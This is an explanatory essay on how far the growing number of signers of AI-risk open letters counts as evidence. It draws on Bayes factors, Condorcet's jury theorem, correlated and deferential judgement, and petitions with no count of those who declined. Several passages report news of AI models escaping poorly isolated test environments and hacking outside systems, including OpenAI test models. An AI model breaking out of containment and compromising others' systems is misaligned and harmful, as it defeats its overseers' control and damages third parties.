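# Counting endorsers of AI risk concern: when agreement is evidence and when it repeats itself

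## Who has endorsed concern about AI risk, and how an endorsement counts as evidence

An endorsement of concern about AI risk is a public act, such as a signature, speech or declaration, expressing the view that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. "Catastrophe" usually means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. Since March 2023, many endorsements have come through open letters that researchers, company staff, politicians and celebrities have signed. Governments have also issued declarations, and pollsters have surveyed researchers, but the open letters come with a running count of names.

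When counts like these show that many informed people are worried, that is sometimes a good reason to think there is probably something to worry about. Two doctors who examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis give the patient better grounds for believing it than one doctor would. But if the second doctor only read the first one's notes, the patient still has only one independent diagnosis. How far the growing number of endorsers should move someone who is unsure about AI risk depends on whether the endorsers reached their views separately or took them from one another, and on what exactly they signed.

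### The letters and their wording

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter warns that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories will not stop. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signers on 29 March. By August 2026 the counter on FLI's page stood at 31,810.

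Two months after the pause letter, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signers hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They give no probability and do not ask for a pause. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories on the day of release. Those named in CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta had signed.

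Two more appeals followed in the autumn of 2025. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that in September more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" for AI development by the end of 2026. In October the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its Statement on Superintelligence, though its own website gives a September date. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* reported more than 700 signers at launch, and FLI showed 134,015 by August 2026. FLI invites visitors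 to its website to add their names, so that total is not a count of experts.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a different sort of list because its organisers present it as a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced systems. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signers on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the count had passed 1,300 by September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then race "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

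The endorsers do not ask for the slowdown itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says explicitly that the text contains no call for a stop or a pause. But Gold (2026), in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. A tally based on headlines would have wrongly counted over a thousand people as calling for a slowdown.

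On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* describes the proposal as a response to cases in which AI models escaped poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. The signers' immediate concern is AI that can carry out cyberattacks, and they want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from external networks at first.

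The newest list, from 18 November 2026, targets only Anthropic. On the eve of the company's stock market debut, the signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 names before the debut. The Center for AI Safety, which led the effort, put the number above 1,000 in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

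### Why the totals do not add up

The latest counts for these seven texts add up to roughly 169,000. There is no single claim that all the signers share, and the total is not a count of people.

That a risk exists, that it deserves priority and that development should slow are separate claims, and many people accept one without the next. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement in May 2023, two months after FLI had asked every laboratory to pause. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* notes that no major AI company paused. Someone can think extinction is a real possibility and still think a six-month pause is useless. Someone could also want the pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, since the pause letter also covered propaganda and lost jobs. *The MisAnthropic Statement* carries the name of Guillaume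 Verdon, who has campaigned for faster AI development as "Beff Jezos". His signature is evidence about what he thinks of Anthropic, and counting it as fear of AI would be a mistake.

Signers can disagree even about what a single text means. The press described the October 2025 statement as a call for a ban. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

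The names also overlap. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement and the October 2026 letter, so a total would count each of them at least three times. Dario Amodei, Dawn Song, Anca Dragan and John Schulman appear on both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the climate writer Bill McKibben appear on both CAIS lists. A new letter can therefore make support appear to grow even if it adds no new people.

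An old letter can also keep gaining signatures after opinion has stopped shifting. The pause letter went from about 1,100 signatures to almost 32,000 with its wording unchanged. Some of the later signers may have changed their minds about AI, but others may have already held the same view and only learned of the letter later.

### What a signature runs together

Counting the names on a list lumps together each signer's evidence, belief and public report. The evidence is what the person has observed, measured or worked out. The belief is how probable the person thinks the claim is after weighing that evidence. The report is the signature itself. Readers see only the report and have to infer the belief and the evidence from it.

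The comments that some people attached to *Pacing the Frontier* help separate the evidence they offer from what they believe and why they signed. Dawn Song, who studies computer security, cited results from two evaluation projects, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Readers can examine that evidence without considering who Song is or how many others signed. Laura Weidinger wrote that "if it's true" that AI will be as transformational as electricity, society had better be deliberate about introducing it. She leaves open whether AI will be that transformational. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that others know it. The organisers of the extinction statement had the same aim in 2023. That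 is a good reason to sign, but an outsider can learn little from it about how likely Schulman thinks a catastrophe is.

Others signed with reservations that the count does not show. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but who signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Evan Hubinger, by contrast, believes there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, CBS News reports. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If Hubinger and Sawyer were on the same list, each would add one to the count.

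People's public statements can also overstate or understate what they believe. Elon Musk was the most prominent signer of the 2023 pause letter, and Castanet recalls that he was quietly founding an AI company at the time. Perhaps he believed every word of the letter and saw no other way to influence the race, but his signature alone doesn't show whether he did. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that executives and senior researchers tone down for the press what they fear in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, but if he is right, the public record understates concern among the people with the closest view of the technology.

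A signature may also be forged, or the signer may agree with only part of the text. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), Future of Life Institute staff explain that they wrote the letter in consultation with a few experts and heads of nonprofits, and that the other signers learned of it only when asked to sign. They add that not all signers agree with it completely, and that pranksters or malicious actors had put false names on the early list. CAIS confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, which addresses forgery but doesn't show whether they agreed with the whole text.

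*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), praises the July 2026 letter for its careful construction. The letter separates preparing to intervene from intervening now, uses "pacing" rather than "pause", and does not spell out the full scope of the existential threat. People who disagree about how bad things are could therefore all sign. This skilful coalition-building increases the number of signatures, but each one reveals less about what the signer believes.

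### How far one endorser should move an estimate

The Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a researcher would have a 60% chance of signing a letter if AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Her signature then has a Bayes factor of 60/30, or 2, in favor of the claim that AI poses such a risk. If she were 60% likely to sign either way, perhaps out of loyalty to a friend, the factor would be 1 and her signature would be no evidence, however eminent she is.

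A Bayes factor multiplies the odds that a claim is true. A reader who gives the claim a 5% probability has odds of 1 to 19 in its favour. One endorsement with a Bayes factor of 2 doubles those odds to 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2 in 21, or about 9.5%.

Suppose ten people like her receive the letter and all ten sign. If each signature doubles the odds, ten signatures multiply them by 1,024. The odds are then 1,024 to 19, a probability of about 98%. Ten modest pieces of evidence have moved the reader from thinking the claim improbable to being nearly certain of it.

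The multiplication is legitimate only if the ten opinions are conditionally independent. Two opinions are conditionally independent if, once you know the truth, learning one doesn't help you predict the other. Such opinions can still be correlated. Two doctors who examine a patient separately will agree more often than chance because both are responding to the same illness. Conditional independence requires that they have no other reason to agree, such as a shared textbook with an error in it or a glance at each other's notes.

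Suppose instead that nine of the ten sign whatever the first one signs. Once she has signed, each of the nine is certain to sign whether the claim is true or false. Each of their signatures therefore has a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

| Names on the letter | Probability if all are conditionally independent | Probability if one endorses and the rest copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
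| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 98% | 9.5% |

The factor of 2 is made up to keep the arithmetic simple, but a naive count fails even with a much smaller factor. Suppose each of the 1,134 employees on the July 2026 list gets a factor of only 1.01, which makes a signature almost worthless as evidence, and all of them are treated as independent. The combined factor is still close to 80,000, and a reader who started at 5% ends above 99.9%. Nobody should accept that result, because the calculation leaves out every employee who saw the statement and did not sign, and it treats people who share a handful of employers as separate witnesses. The signers had also all just heard the same news. Gold notes that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its test models had broken out of a lab environment and hacked another company.

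The opposite assumption, that everyone is repeating one colleague's opinion, is no more believable. Song had her own evaluation data, and people at rival companies have worked on different unreleased systems. On the scale of the ten-person example, the real lists therefore fall somewhere between 9.5% and 98%, so the same number of signatures could provide anything from slight support to near certainty.

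## Condorcet's jury theorem and its two assumptions

The best-known mathematical case for trusting a crowd is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that all voters have the same probability of picking the correct answer, called their competence, and that it exceeds one half. He also assumed that the voters are independent, so that learning that one of them is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Given both assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If the theorem applied to AI risk, the majority of a few hundred researchers who were each right 60% of the time would almost certainly be right.

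### How a majority outperforms its members

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, derives the formula from three voters who are each right two times out of three. The probability that the first two are right and the third is wrong is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. Any of the three could be the wrong one, so exactly two are right with probability 12/27. All three are right with probability 8/27. The majority is therefore right with probability 20/27, about 74%, compared with 67% for a single voter.

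The same counting works for any odd number of voters n with competence p. Write m for a bare majority, (n + 1)/2. Then

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ

where h runs from m to n, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly h voters are right. The formula multiplies the voters' probabilities together, which is legitimate only if the voters are independent.

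With 101 voters, a competence of 0.6 gives a correct majority about 98% of the time, and 0.55 gives about 84%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. At 0.6, the expected number of correct votes is about 61, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the count rarely drops below the 51 needed for a majority. If voters do worse than chance, with a competence of 0.45, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

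The 98% is the chance of a correct majority before anyone has voted. After the vote, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin. If each voter is right 60% of the time whichever answer is true, one vote has a Bayes factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In a vote of 51 to 50, fifty votes on each side cancel out, so a reader who started at even odds ends at 60%, as if she had heard from one voter. A vote of 61 to 40 leaves 21 uncancelled votes, with a combined Bayes factor of about 5,000. An open letter doesn't count the people who disagree, so its readers don't know the margin.

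Condorcet's assumption that everyone is equally competent also matters. If five specialists are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. If 96 people who are each right 51% of the time join them and everyone gets one vote, the majority is right only about 69% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, such differences in competence are the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better. Anyone can sign the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, so the theorem doesn't show that today's list is better evidence than the much shorter one at its launch.

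### Dependence between people who never talk

Preventing voters from communicating does not make their votes independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a panel of economists late in 2007 whether a recession is coming, and doesn't let them communicate. The economists still read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. They also share theoretical assumptions, such as that certain credit derivatives will not all lose value together. Even bad weather could affect all their judgments, by giving them headaches. If several of the economists turn out to be wrong, we should suspect that the figures or the theory misled them, and therefore expect the others to be wrong too.

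A common cause is anything that shapes several people's opinions at once, as the published figures do here. To see how much damage it can do, suppose a group of experts all rely on one body of evidence. With probability 0.8 the evidence is sound, and each expert has a 0.7 chance of being right. With probability 0.2 it is misleading, and each has only a 0.2 chance of being right. Their average competence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so testing one of these experts on many such questions would show the same 60% success rate as before.

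| Size of group | Majority right if experts are independent | Majority right if experts share the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

With eleven experts, the shared evidence makes little difference, because adding members still cancels out individual errors, such as a misread figure or a lapse after a bad night's sleep. With 101, these errors have already cancelled out, and whether the majority is right depends on whether the evidence is sound. If the evidence is misleading, another thousand experts would not help, because they would all be reading the same evidence.

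The dependence in this example would be easy to miss between two experts. If one is right, the probability that the other is right rises from 60% to 67%. If one is wrong, it falls to 50%. That dependence is enough to lower the ceiling on a very large group's accuracy from 100% to 80%.

The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had one obvious influence in common, the news of the OpenAI test models' escape. That news made them all more likely to be right if the incident is a fair sign of how more capable systems will behave, but misled them all if it was a fluke of one badly built environment. A reader can't determine which is true by counting the signatories.

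### The conditional theorem and Dietrich's dilemma

A standard way to deal with common causes goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two things tend to occur together but neither affects the other, they become independent once you hold all their common causes fixed. In the example above, once you know that the evidence is sound, each expert has a 0.7 chance of being right, whether or not the other is.

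The conditional jury theorem builds on this by assuming that voters are independent given certain facts, and that each voter's competence exceeds one half whatever those facts turn out to be. As in Condorcet's version, it follows that larger groups are more likely to reach a correct majority, and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The theorem leaves open which facts to hold fixed. Many authors fix only the correct answer, such as whether the defendant is guilty, which gives the same conditional independence that a reader needs to multiply Bayes factors.

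Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no choice of which facts to hold fixed makes both competence and independence believable. If you fix only the correct answer, competence is plausible, because badly misleading evidence is the exception and a judge will be right in most cases. But independence fails. If you learned that a defendant was guilty and that 99 of the first 100 voters chose to acquit, you would conclude that something had misled them and expect the next voter to acquit too.

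Suppose instead that you hold fixed everything the voters have in common, including the evidence and their discussion beforehand. Independence is now plausible, since only private differences remain. But some circumstances are misleading, and in those the voters do worse than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* gives the example of an innocent defendant who happens to look exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Most jurors will vote to convict him, and a bigger jury is more likely to convict.

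The theorem can seem better founded than it is because people defend its two assumptions using different probabilities. They defend competence by thinking of a voter's record across many problems, and independence by thinking of several voters facing one problem. The theorem requires both assumptions to hold under the same probability.

Dietrich thinks that checking whether voters are competent on a particular problem might be harder than finding the correct answer. If the evidence strongly suggests one answer, an observer can predict that most voters will choose it. Their competence is then close to either 1 or 0, but she can't tell which without knowing the answer herself. Similarly, if nearly everyone who had studied a persuasive argument that AI will escape human control agreed with it, their agreement would look the same whether the argument was sound or had a flaw that most of them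 had missed.

### Larger groups that do better but stay fallible

The problem with the premises also shows in the theorem's implausible conclusion. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that a majority of 100,000 independent voters, each with a 0.51 probability of being right, would be right with probability 0.99999999987. No real electorate is nearly that reliable on factual questions, so they looked for weaker premises.

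In their competence-sensitive theorem, the voters are independent given the whole problem, meaning the correct answer and all the common causes. Competence can vary from problem to problem and may sometimes fall below one half. But each level of competence above one half must be at least as likely as the level equally far below it, so 0.7 must be at least as likely as 0.3. All the voters must still be equally competent on any given problem.

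From these premises Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups are still at least as likely to be right as smaller ones, but the probability no longer approaches 1. A problem is easy if competence on it exceeds one half, difficult if it is below one half, and neutral if it is exactly one half. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the problem is easy plus half the probability that it is neutral. If a panel of economists faces easy problems 80% of the time and difficult ones 20% of the time, adding economists brings the majority's success rate towards 80%.

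The experts in the table above reach the same limit, although they don't quite meet the condition. Their competence is 0.2 with probability 0.2, but it is never the matching 0.8. Changing the 0.2 competence to 0.3 would satisfy the condition and leave the limit at 80%.

Without this condition, a large group can do worse than one person. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half the problems are easy and half are difficult. Each voter has a 0.99 probability of being right on an easy problem and 0.49 on a difficult one. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall. A small group does about as well, since it is still right almost half the time on difficult problems. A huge group is right only 50% of the time, because each voter's slight tendency to err on difficult problems makes the majority almost certain to be wrong on them.

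This version also changes how to judge discussion before a vote. In Condorcet's version, discussion seems only to do harm, because it gives voters more influences in common. In this version, any influences they share are part of the problem, and the voters remain independent given the problem. Discussion can then help by making everyone more competent, though it can also spread misleading evidence to people who would otherwise have missed it. So years of argument among AI researchers about risk are not in themselves a reason to dismiss their agreement.

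When people judge the same body of evidence, the size of the group soon stops mattering. After the first hundred or so, the majority's chance of being right is limited by how likely that evidence is to be sound, and another thousand endorsers don't raise that limit. A reader who wants to know more has to look at the evidence or find people who have different evidence.

### Following a leader without losing independence

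Estlund points out that two people who both defer to the same famous researcher can still be independent in the sense the theorem requires, even though such a researcher looks like the clearest example of a common cause. The theorem requires only that whether one voter is correct be independent of whether another is, so votes can be related to other people's. Estlund disagrees here with philosophers such as John Rawls, who held that influence of this kind plainly rules independence out.

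His proof is an example with a leader who is right 80% of the time and does not vote, and two followers. Each follower agrees with the leader 60% of the time and is right 60% of the time. The results for 100 questions are as follows.

| | Both followers right | Only one right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right (80 questions) | 26 | 48 | 6 |
| Leader wrong (20 questions) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

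The 48 questions that only one follower gets right split evenly between the two, so each is right on 60 of the 100 questions. The first follower is right on 36 of the 60 questions that the second gets right. That is again 60%, so one being right doesn't change the chance that the other is. Estlund compares this with a case in which the same two people ignore the leader and are right only 55% of the time. Deferring to the leader makes them more competent, and their answers are still independent of each other. If the same could be arranged for a group of 101 people, the chance of a correct majority would rise from 84% to 98%.

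The reply works only if the followers choose well when to disagree. Estlund shows that following the leader does not itself violate independence if the followers' competence is at least as high as their rate of agreement with the leader, provided that both figures and the leader's competence are at least 0.5. People who defer blindly fail this test. For example, a reader might vote as a newspaper's editorials recommend seven times out of ten and pick the three exceptions no better than at random. If the newspaper is right 70% of the time, she is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the time, but she would need to reach 70% to pass. At the extreme, people who always follow the same fallible leader are all right or all wrong together, so they amount to one opinion.

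Passing the test isn't enough either, since two followers could be copying each other. The example also works only because two differences nearly cancel. When the leader is right, both followers are right on 26 of the 80 questions, fewer than the 31 you would expect if they were choosing separately. When the leader is wrong, they are both right on 10 of the 20, where you would expect 5. That makes 36 of 100 in total, the number that independence requires. Estlund set out only to show that deference and independence can coexist, and he has, but it would be surprising if they often did.

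Simpler models of deference are less encouraging. In one, each voter copies the leader with probability r and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right with probability p. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − r) × p. A huge group's majority is then right only if that exceeds one half, so r must be below 1 − 1/(2p). If p is 0.55 and voters copy more than about 9% of the time, a huge group is wrong whenever its leader is.

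Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, add that the better a leader is, the worse this problem gets. Rational voters who know that the leader is more reliable than they are will always follow, so the majority is exactly as reliable as the leader, however many people vote. If the leader is less reliable than the voters, they ignore the leader and the theorem holds again. In a milder version, voters who are right 55% of the time follow the leader only sometimes. They have a 20% chance of following a leader who is right 80% of the time, and a 5% chance of following one who is right 60% of the time. A large enough group is more likely to be right with the less reliable leader.

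Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the obvious candidates for opinion leaders on AI risk. Someone who moves towards their view because those two hold it may well be acting sensibly, and may end up closer to the truth. But that person's signature would count as a separate vote only if he or she were good at spotting Hinton's and Bengio's mistakes.

### Whether AI risk is a question for a jury

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether advanced AI will cause human extinction this century is such a question, since it either will or won't. But the signers of the 2023 extinction statement said that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and whether a claim about what should happen has a correct answer depends partly on one's view of ethics. Dietrich and Spiekermann raise the same issue about the 2016 referendum on whether the United Kingdom "should" remain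 in the European Union. A reader could set the value judgement aside and ask only whether the signers are right that the risk of extinction is serious, but then someone has to decide how large a risk counts as serious.

The theorem requires that the correct answer not depend on what the group decides. Even a plain prediction such as "AI will cause extinction" can be hard to fit to this requirement, because people who warn about AI are trying to change what happens. If their warnings lead governments to prevent a catastrophe, the prediction turns out false because people listened. We could instead ask what would happen if developers and governments carried on as they are, but if anyone acts on the warnings, nobody will observe the answer.

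Competence also depends on how specific the claim is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel of climate experts who may easily recognise that temperatures will rise, yet be unlikely to recognise that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, even if that is true. Competence can fall below one half when the truth is that narrow. "AI could cause a catastrophe" is broad, like the claim that temperatures will rise. "AI will kill everyone within ten years" is much narrower, so endorsers could be competent on the first claim but not the second.

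The theorem also requires the endorsers to be voting on the same question. The main open letters since 2023 make different claims, and even the signers of one letter disagree about what it asks for. Suppose 60 signers of a letter are saying that extinction is likely, and another 60 are saying that companies need better safety tests. The formula can be applied to each group of 60 but not to all 120 together, because there is no single claim that all 120 could be right or wrong about.

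The assumption that endorsers do better than chance is the harder one to check, because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, suggest that experts could rate one another's competence when there is no record of successful predictions. In a small field, though, these ratings would partly reflect who is famous and who agrees with whom.

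Dietrich argues more generally that people are rarely worse than chance for long, because anyone who noticed that they were usually wrong could start giving the opposite answer and become usually right. This is a good argument about judges or weather forecasters, who see at least some of their mistakes. It is weaker for researchers who study extinction risk, because they could be wrong in either direction for a whole career without finding out.

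Researchers could check the dated predictions that some endorsers and some sceptics have made on related questions, such as how quickly AI would improve or whether models would try to get around their restrictions. If the endorsers' predictions had come true more often, that would be a reason to think them competent about how AI systems develop. It would be weaker evidence about extinction, because someone could foresee all of those developments and still be wrong about whether people will manage to contain the results.

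## Lists that show only those who signed

A petition shows who signed it, but not who declined, who disagreed or who never heard of it. A jury vote of nine to three, by contrast, records both sides. Without a count of the people who didn't sign, readers can learn very little from the number of names, even if every signer is competent and nobody copied anyone else.

### Three hundred names from a field of ten thousand

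Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers. If AI poses a serious risk, about 500 of them would sign a letter that warns of it. If it doesn't, about 400 would sign anyway, because they misread the evidence or like the people behind the letter. An organiser who wants 300 names can find them either way, though she may have to send more emails if the risk is small. The probability of a 300-name list is close to 1 whether or not AI poses a serious risk, so the list's Bayes factor is close to 1.

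A reader who looked only at the names would get a very different answer. Each signature is 5/4 as probable if the risk is serious as if it isn't, and multiplying 300 such factors gives a thirty-digit number. This calculation fails, even if all 300 signers made up their minds alone, because it leaves out the refusals. A refusal has a probability of 95% if the risk is serious and 96% if it isn't, so each one multiplies the odds by 95/96, or about 0.99. Several thousand refusals can cancel all 300 signatures.

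If the organiser picks people at random and reports how many she asked, the reader can take the refusals into account. The table shows how much evidence 300 signatures then provide, again treating the researchers as conditionally independent.

| Researchers invited | Share who signed | Bayes factor of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 5% | about 1,400 in favour of serious risk |
| 6,700 | 4.5% | about 1 |
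| 7,500 | 4% | about 4,700 against serious risk |

The same 300 names can be strong evidence for or against the claim, depending on how many people were invited to sign. The refusal rate is as useful as the number invited, since either can be worked out from the other. However, organisers rarely pick people at random, and a 50% signing rate among an organiser's friends is little evidence of what the field thinks. Non-responses are also hard to interpret, because someone who never opened the email has not refused to sign.

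A count can also be informative if the pool is so small that the organisers would have struggled to collect that many signatures. In a field of 6,500 researchers, about 325 would sign if the risk were serious and about 260 if it weren't. The chance that at least 300 are willing to sign is about 93% in the first case and 0.7% in the second. If the organisers ask everyone and get at least 300 signatures, the Bayes factor is about 130.

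### Petitions on climate and evolution

The Oregon Petition shows that a long list of signers can represent a small share of the people eligible to sign. From 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, mailed Americans a card to sign against the Kyoto Protocol, the UN treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Signers declared that there was no convincing evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic warming. More than 31,000 people signed, about 9,000 of them with doctorates. But a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical field, including engineering and medicine, was enough to qualify. More than ten million Americans hold such a degree, so roughly 0.3% of those eligible signed. The organisers counted 39 climatologists among the signers.

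Among ten million graduates, some will reject almost any scientific finding, and a signing rate of 0.3% is about what one would expect even if the evidence for dangerous warming were overwhelming. The petition does disprove the claim that no scientist doubts that evidence, since one scientist's genuine signature is enough.

*A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism* set a stricter entry rule. Signers need a doctorate in a field such as biology, chemistry, engineering or computer science, or a medical degree and a professorship. They say they are sceptical that random mutation and natural selection can account for the complexity of life. The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that promotes intelligent design, launched the list in 2001 with about 100 names, and it eventually passed 1,000. In 2005 the archaeologist R. Joe Brandon noticed that only about 80 of the signers at the time had expertise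 relevant to evolution. He started a counter-petition, which spread by word of mouth and collected signatures from 7,733 scientists in four days.

Requiring a doctorate instead of a bachelor's degree shrinks the pool, but it is still so large that a thousand dissenters are easy to find. Brandon's petition shows that anyone who made the effort could have collected a longer list, which is a good reason not to be impressed by the shorter one, but it doesn't supply the missing denominator either.

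The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, had already made the point as a joke. In 2003 it launched Project Steve, a statement supporting evolution that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, could sign. About 1% of Americans have such a name, so each signer stands for roughly a hundred scientists. The project has more than 1,400 signers, which suggests about 140,000 supporters. By the same ratio, a list of 1,000 dissenters should contain about ten Steves.

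The joke behind Project Steve works because a first name has almost nothing to do with what someone thinks about evolution. A reader can count the Steves on both lists and compare the totals, which is impossible when one side counts doctorates and the other counts anyone with a degree. But Project Steve still omits the Steves who declined to sign, and its organisers may have looked harder for Steves than the Discovery Institute looked for dissenters. Measuring the division of opinion requires a survey, such as the one in 2014 in which about 98% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science accepted that humans have evolved.

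### Who could have signed the AI statements

The 2023 extinction statement had more than 350 signers on its first day. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, draws well over 10,000 people a year, and organisers could probably have found 350 worried people in a crowd that size whatever the evidence was. The Center for AI Safety's published list gives the signers' names but not the number of people the center approached. When a well-known researcher is missing, readers can't tell from the list whether that person refused, missed the email or was never asked.

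Anyone online can sign the Future of Life Institute's letters, so there is no list of invitations from which to calculate a refusal rate. The pool of potential signers is everyone who heard about a letter, and its size depends mostly on publicity.

The share of eligible people who signed is easier to work out for *Pacing the Frontier*, because only employees of frontier AI companies could sign, and the companies know how many people they employ. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports roughly 1,400 signers, which would be 10% of 14,000 eligible employees or 5% of 28,000. Even the correct percentage wouldn't show how many would have signed if the danger were small. Signing rates for each team would help readers estimate that, since people who build the models and people hired to study their risks have different reasons to sign.

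Some smaller groups can be counted in full, including those who didn't sign. The 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, went to three pioneers of deep learning. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, did not, and he has argued in public that such fears are misplaced. Three people is a tiny sample, and counting them avoids selection bias only if the reader chooses the group before looking at the answers. Searching through lists of prizewinners until one shows near-unanimous concern would bring the bias back.

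News reports can also leave out the denominator. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* relayed an Axios investigation with more than two dozen sources. "Multiple" employees told Axios that executives might put profit before safety. The investigation may well have uncovered something important, but a reader can't infer from it what share of the staff shares that concern.

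### Palisade Research's twelve interviews

In the autumn of 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published video interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more and calls that figure ridiculously high. Most readers will have learned of the interviews from headlines such as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* in The Jerusalem Post, which doesn't show how the researchers were chosen.

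Palisade acknowledges in its FAQ that the sample for its interview series is not representative, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Palisade approached people through its own contacts. Those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 when SMARTmania wrote about them.

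Each of these steps could favour worried people. Palisade Research's *About Palisade* describes the organisation's mission as "raising policymaker awareness about AI risks" and slowing potentially dangerous research. Its fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, adds that Palisade supports people who explain those risks to the public, and that it helped Nate Soares prepare for interviews about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. An organisation like that will know many worried people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the wider community "a small world" and mentions that two of its most prominent members, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other.

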